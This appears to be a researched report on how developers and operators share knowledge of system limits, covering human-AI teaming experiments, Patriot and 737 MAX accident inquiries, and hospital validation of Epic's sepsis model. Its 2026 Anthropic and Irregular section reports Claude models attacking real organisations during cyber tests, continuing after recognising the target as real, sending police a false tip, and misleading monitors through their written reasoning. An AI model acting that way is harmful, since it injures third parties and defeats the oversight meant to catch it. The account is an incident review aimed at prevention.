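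Another approach is to teach users before they start. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that finds groups of similar cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, and new users learned the resulting rules in an introductory session. In tests on detecting objects in images and answering questions, the method could make people and AI more accurate together. The lessons are based on where people go wrong as well as where the AI does, so a developer that wanted to use the method would need records of how an operator's staff had responded to the system.

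### Whether the team beats its better member

If a vendor shows that staff do better with its tool than without it, we still don't know whether the tool would do even better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. Most of the AI systems tested were not generative.

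To combine scores on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from people with AI would beat one from people alone about 67% of the time. But the experimenters would have got better results on average by leaving the whole task to either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone. Compared with that stronger performer, people with AI had a g of −0.23 and, on the same assumption, would do better about 44% of the time.

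The average hides large differences, as the comparison with the better of human or AI alone shows:

| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

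People and AI together did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, so it is unclear whether combining the two produced a gain there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each answered the whole question and the person made the final decision. Like the bird and review tasks, the last two rows suggest that people who are better at a job are also better at judging when to accept help with it.

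This gives an operator another reason to measure how well its staff perform unaided. A hospital could reasonably hope that radiologists who outperform a tool will do even better with it, but it should expect radiologists who do worse than the tool to overrule some of its correct outputs. It may still want them to have the final say for legal or ethical reasons, or because they notice problems that an accuracy score leaves out.

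The review sets a demanding standard by comparing people and AI working together with whichever of the two scored better alone. The higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, particularly in small experiments. An operator also can't choose the better option until it has measured both. The review excludes tasks that people and AI can do only together.

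Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the evidence in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. AI agents find studies and extract the figures, and repeat this as new studies appear. As of 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. As before, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, it shrinks to −0.20 but stays clearly below zero.

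Some findings about design differ from those of the 2024 review, in which explanations made no significant difference. In the newer experiments, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, and combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The experiments being compared differ in many ways, so the explanations may not have caused the gains. The agents may also have made mistakes that nobody caught, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, point to the same shortfall.

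### Which messages changed decisions

The evidence is strongest for messages about particular kinds of case. Descriptions of failures changed which outputs people accepted and could make their decisions more accurate, while general statements about accuracy or testing mostly raised or lowered trust in all outputs. Raising trust can help people who rely too little on a good system, but it can also lead people to accept more of a poor system's mistakes.

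Timing may matter too. Cabrera and colleagues showed each description next to the item it applied to. A recruiter who reads the same description in instructions for use has to remember it later and recognise the CV it applies to. None of these experiments compared a warning on the screen with the same warning in a manual, so it is unknown how much less effective the manual would be.

Participants who learned that a language model was unsure were better at judging its answers but did not choose better answers themselves, because even a specific, well-timed message could not supply the knowledge they lacked. In Bansal's experiment, by contrast, players could buy a perfect answer whenever they doubted the AI, Marvin, so learning to recognise its failures was worth money. An operator that displays warnings therefore also has to give its staff a way to act on them, such as a second reader, an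 interpreter or time to check the original record.

### Crowd workers and trained staff

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel in their experiment, because there was no reason to think the two groups would identify aircraft differently. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gives a reason to think they would. The researchers ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

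In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. The description of the adviser also had more effect on the cadets, who had relevant training. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

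However, the difference may not come from training in AI. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who can do a task need less advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of their skill. The cadets were also volunteers at one American institution and answered three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

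Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it may include trials where the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI's. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it did. If so, many of these "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

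*AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is consistent with the cadets' results. The experiments therefore show reasonably well how newcomers react to an unfamiliar system, but they are a poor guide to how often trained staff will make the same mistakes. Some of the experiments probably also underestimate what trained staff can do with a good description.

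Months of use could also make trained staff worse at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people accept more of a system's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experimenters need plenty of errors to study, so their systems fail often. Bansal's players could expect 15 mistakes in their first 75 rounds, and saw each one immediately. The head-scan tool in the earlier example would miss only two bleeds in 1,000 scans, and the radiologists may not hear about either until the patient comes back.

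## Accident inquiries: what one side knew and the other did not

Experimenters can't easily study mistakes as rare as a missed bleed, but an accident inquiry starts from a mistake that has already happened. Investigators can read internal messages, inspect software and question witnesses, so they can often establish who knew about a system's limits and when.

Three well-documented cases involve conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than AI. Two concern the Patriot air defence system, in 1991 and 2003, and one concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. The fourth case involves Anthropic's Claude models, which the company disclosed in 2026 had attacked real organisations during security tests. The older cases are relevant because the people involved relied on messages, manuals, training and assumptions, as developers and operators of AI systems do. Those cases are not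 evidence of how often language models fail.

### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours before moving to a new site. In the Gulf War, Patriot batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scud missiles, which the system had never been used against. In this case, the developer was the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, and the operators were the batteries.

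The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, examined the software and the Army's records. As GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains, once the radar spots an object, the computer predicts where a Scud would be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on a clock that counts tenths of a second from the moment the crew switches the system on. To get seconds, the computer has to multiply the count by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short by about 0.000000095. After h hours the count is 36,000h, so the error in seconds is about

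36,000h × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034h.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second sounds harmless, but a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

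On 11 February 1991, the project office received data from Israel showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, the system would fail after about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The officials did not make this calculation. They confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. However, they thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

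The Patriot had no built-in recorder. The Israelis attached portable ones and so found a limit that the project office had missed. American batteries could have provided similar data, but US commanders decided not to use the recorders because they feared these might shut the system down.

On 21 February, the project office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and saying that a software change was on its way. The message did not specify how long was too long, so even a careful reader could not have told whether three days counted. The officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. GAO lists interviews with project officials and Army headquarters but none with battery crews, so it is unclear how the crew at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, understood the message.

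On 25 February, the battery protecting the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours. The range gate had shifted five times as far as the system could tolerate, and the battery did not engage an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The crew had probably last restarted the system around 21 February, the day of the warning, or earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, delayed because transport was difficult to arrange in wartime.

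GAO concluded that the software error caused the failure and that restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the shift. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours. Installing new software took at least an hour or two.

A correct clock would have given the crew a chance to fire, though perhaps not to stop the missile. In *Operation Desert Storm*, a second report from 1992, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements. The first report is therefore better evidence about why the battery didn't fire than about how many lives a clearer message would have saved.

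### The Patriot in 2003

By the Iraq War of 2003, the Army had adapted the Patriot to ballistic missiles, but it knew of other weaknesses, including one in the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that this system had performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, adds in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying objects the radar detected.

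Little of this reached the crews in a form they could use. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into one of the accidents, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats, not the weapons Iraq had, and did little to prepare them for false alarms. Hawley describes routine drills that taught crews how to operate the equipment but seldom how to judge whether it was right. He also thinks the Patriot's reputation from 1991 encouraged uncritical trust.

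On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew near the border between Kuwait and Iraq saw a symbol on its screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, apparently heading for them. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had no direct link to the wider air picture, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. The object was a British Tornado returning to base, and both of its crew died. Within days, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after his instruments warned him that a radar was targeting him. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

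The British inquiry attributed the Tornado's loss to the battery crew's training, the broad criteria by which the software recognised anti-radiation missiles, the rules for firing in self-defence, the battery's isolation and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training made them unlikely to wait.

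The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but no such attack came. The Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, a rate chosen for illustration, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that knew only that the software classified 99.99% of sorties correctly would have had good reason to trust its alarms, even though nearly a third of them would have been wrong.

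The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training. It published only a summary of its findings, so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave to each cause. Hawley's account is more detailed, but Hawley was a specialist who had long argued that the Army was neglecting the human side of automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

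Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. They first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far with each activation. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single sensor fault could set it off.

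Boeing also had a warning from a simulator test in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS coming on unexpectedly and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the test. The committee also criticised Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf for not passing on some of what they knew.

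In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing that Boeing had extended the function. The technical pilot may not have known either. In messages from November 2016, he wrote as though he had just discovered the extension in a simulator. Boeing's engineers knew, so the information may have been lost inside Boeing before it could reach anyone else. Prosecutors later charged the technical pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

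Boeing had commercial reasons to describe the MAX as little different from its predecessor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The House committee also found a warning in notes from a 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more work on certification and training.

Pilots and airlines therefore believed that they were getting a slightly modified 737, and that an alert would warn them if the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On most MAX aircraft the alert did not work, because the software activated it only if the aircraft had an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell airlines until after the first accident.

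Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS. Boeing first sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms without naming MCAS, and named the function a few days later. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also crashed after a false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its crew had cut the electric power to the tail control, as Boeing's procedure required, but could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

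The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, commercial pressure, weak oversight and the concealment of information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. Several were Boeing's, including missing guidance on MCAS and reliance on a single sensor. Others were on the operator's side, such as incomplete records of a fault on the previous flight.

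The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the four-second assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). When Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS, it simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In both accidents, that failure also set off several other warnings that competed for the pilots' attention, so they faced much harder conditions than those Boeing had tested.

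The second accident also shows the limits of disclosure. By then airlines knew that MCAS existed and had a procedure for switching it off, but MCAS still relied on one sensor. The Ethiopian crew used the procedure, but it did not work under the conditions at the time.

### Anthropic and Irregular, 2026

Researchers use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well a model can attack computer systems. They ask the model to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, built such exercises for Anthropic, which ran unreleased Claude models on them without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic had built the model and wrote its instructions, while Irregular had built the network those instructions described, so neither firm was strictly the developer or the operator.

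Irregular knew how it had set up the network and that some exercises need the internet. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be unrealistic. Anthropic had already described milder forms of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in its system cards.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not state which systems were off limits. For one exercise, the instructions also included the fictional company's name and the internal addresses of the model's target.

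In fact, the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms that neither was aware of. Axios corrected the first version of its article, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, because the models had an open connection and had not escaped from a sealed environment.

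Neither firm's account reveals what one had told the other about internet access. Perhaps someone gave a wrong answer, or perhaps nobody asked. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but it also defends controlled access as sometimes necessary, so a setting meant for other exercises might have stayed on. Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two firms could have:

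- tested every possible route to the internet before starting
- monitored the logs while the exercises ran
- reviewed the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards.

Irregular also normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but in this case it overlooked a little-known website with the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its simulated target and attacked the real company instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued.

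Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It initially found three incidents, which affected three organisations, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

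#### Who fixed what

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it now asks outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the exercise can be solved, and to monitor it live. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope.

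Anthropic also wants prompts to set boundaries with instructions instead of descriptions of the environment. When the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, the model may treat real websites as part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. Operators could do the same for their staff. The instruction "do not enter patients' names" remains a sound precaution even if a changed setting makes "the tool does not process patients' names" misleading.

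Irregular plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agree them with its customers. It also intends to recheck fictional names before each run, improve its monitoring and form an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of what it had already fixed.

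Documentation of this kind would matter to more than one customer. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the environments behind Anthropic's disclosure, a disclosure by Meta and a separate incident involving OpenAI. A supplier that serves several developers can repeat the same unverified assumption for all of them, and each developer may think it alone has the problem.

Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found a similarly low rate in its first review, with six harmful runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A connection test on the affected machines could have revealed the problem before any run began.

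Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two firms may be defining the issue differently, since Irregular focuses on the exercise with the duplicated name, but neither explains the discrepancy.

#### A changing explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had partly withdrawn this explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote.

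Researchers at Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A better briefing might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but not all of it.

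The reruns also showed that one model was less reliable than it had first appeared. This internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and Anthropic's first account cautiously presented this as a possible sign that newer models behave better. When the researchers restarted the same run from different points, the model continued the attack in most cases.

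Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks.

Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a company report without the investigation's wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but they report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

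### Different gaps, different remedies

| Case | What was missing | What supplying it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | A maximum running time | One calculation and one more sentence |
| Patriot, 2003 | Practice in recognising false alarms | New training, and perhaps slower reactions to real missiles |
| 737 MAX | An account of MCAS and its reliance on one sensor | New pages in the manual, and possibly costly simulator training |
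| Anthropic and Irregular | Confirmation that the machines were offline | A connection test before each evaluation |

The project office had no commercial reason to withhold the 20-hour limit from the battery crews. Anthropic and Irregular gained nothing from leaving the internet connection unchecked, although Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. These two cases support the earlier point that candid organisations can fail to combine what they know, and stronger incentives to disclose would have done little to prevent either failure.

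Boeing's case comes closer to the economists' models, because disclosing the missing information could have cost it money. But airlines could hardly ask about MCAS if they had never heard of it, so they could not treat Boeing's silence as bad news.

A paragraph about misclassification would probably have changed little for the Patriot crews in 2003. They had a minute to act and had been trained to trust the screen. To learn the lesson, they would have needed drills that mixed false alarms with real ones. Such training is also risky, because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may be killed.

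In each case, the people who supplied the system or its instructions also relied on an unverified assumption about conditions. The project office assumed batteries ran for less than eight hours, and Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds. The Army's trainers assumed the software's classifications would usually be right in Iraq. Anthropic assumed Irregular's machines were offline. Writing an assumption down gives the other side a chance to object. If the project office had written that its advice assumed a restart at least every eight hours, a crew on its third day would have known that the advice did not fit its situation.

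### Hindsight and unseen cases

The 20-hour calculation looks obvious to anyone who knows what happened at the barracks. In February 1991, the project office was adapting its software to an unfamiliar missile, and it modified the software six times during the conflict. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) reported experiments in which people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who did not, and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. Investigators are prone to the same bias, and can reduce it by asking what a competent person would have done with the messages available at the time, including all the warnings that came to nothing.

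Inquiries also select cases by their outcome. Suppose investigators find vague warnings in eight of ten failed deployments. If 800 of 1,000 successful deployments also had vague warnings, vagueness would be equally common in both groups and would not help to predict failure. The Army sent its message of 21 February to other Patriot users as well, but GAO investigated only the battery that failed to stop a Scud.

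The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They also had no information about MCAS, but they cut the power to the tail control and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. So it was possible to survive without knowing about MCAS, although two flights are too few to show how much knowing would have improved the odds. The crew's maintenance entry left out some of what they had experienced, so the next crew did not get a useful warning.

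Even thorough inquiries can disagree about causes. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false sensor reading on Flight 302 to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought the sensor had probably hit a bird and that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew's performance. Ethiopia had an airline to protect, and the United States had a manufacturer. Anthropic and Irregular have a similar interest in how people divide the blame between them, and most of what the public knows about their case comes from the two firms.

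Many failures never reach an inquiry because nobody notices them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports a later disclosure that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police received the tip on 18 July and flagged it as spam. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

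After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than any accident inquiry could read. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, but it could find only what the software and Claude could recognise. When Anthropic tested a different set of monitors on the known incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

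## What operators find when they test systems themselves

Operators can test a system on their own cases, which is called local validation, and learn where it fails before an accident happens. Hospitals have done this repeatedly with software that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognise sepsis while it is developing.

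### One hospital checks Epic's figures

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The researchers described their test as the first independent one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

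They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

Wong and colleagues mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

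The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. To use the model, a hospital must also choose a threshold, the score at which the software alerts staff. The researchers chose 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their figures imply these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts would have come too late to help. Only 183 of them, or about one in 38 of all alerts, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

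### Why the figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to two differences in definition. He does not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used clinical criteria as well as codes, and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened.

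The timing matters because a patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is easy to recognise as a possible sepsis case. The first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could achieve a good AUC partly by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would not help them.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes its reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that in real use it would probably have caught the 183 patients. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, by the research organisation Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that Epic wrote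 to Pew objecting to the researchers' use of a different definition of sepsis and saying that they had overlooked two published studies.

The complaint about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 the model did miss. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The point about tuning is stronger, but if the model needs local work before it performs as advertised, a hospital has to know that before switching it on.

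### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own records. The new version addressed several criticisms from the Michigan study, published the year before, though this doesn't prove that the study prompted the changes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model first. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

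| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, so this time its figures were close, although results varied more between hospitals than Epic's figures did. The second version also outperformed the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, at all four systems.

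The thresholds differed greatly. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

The last row of the table shows another limit. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before they had a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

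The hospitals were already acting on the alerts during this test, which may have improved the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

A silent test avoids this problem because the model produces scores that no clinician sees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports one that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals before deciding whether to use the second version. On the same 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they applied.

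Even under a single definition, Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. This difference matters to ward staff, but the overall figure doesn't show it. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. These visits probably raised the overall AUC, because it is easier to tell a very sick patient from someone with a sprained ankle than from another very sick patient.

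Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they used only each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The paper is a preprint, and the other two studies found smaller drops with different methods. But nurses receive alerts throughout a patient's stay, so the repeated checks are closer to their experience.

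By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals that used the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Published tests had shown the first version's weaknesses four years earlier, and the replacement had been available for nearly three years. None of these studies measured whether either version saves lives.

### How many hospitals test

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues studied local testing in US hospitals in a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive adds that testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. The last difference matters most for the exchange between developer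 and operator, because hospitals that bought a model knew least about it but tested less often.

Newer federal figures are higher. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 71% had tested all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use the stricter count:

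| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |

Belonging to a larger system made much more difference than the number of beds. One reason may be that a system can test a model once for all its hospitals. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes even if all the test patients came from a large one elsewhere. The small hospital may not be able to use such a test to set its own threshold, given how much the thresholds for Epic's model varied.

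The person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, answered the survey, but 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. About half of the hospitals replied. The survey didn't ask how they ran their tests, so a hospital that looked at 30 records counts the same as Mass General Brigham. The figures are therefore better evidence of which hospitals lack testing than of how good the testing is, and they may not apply to banks or city governments.

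### Advertised figures that regulators challenged

Some advertised figures are too extreme for any customer to verify. Pieces Technologies sells generative AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious false statements) of less than 1 in 100,000.

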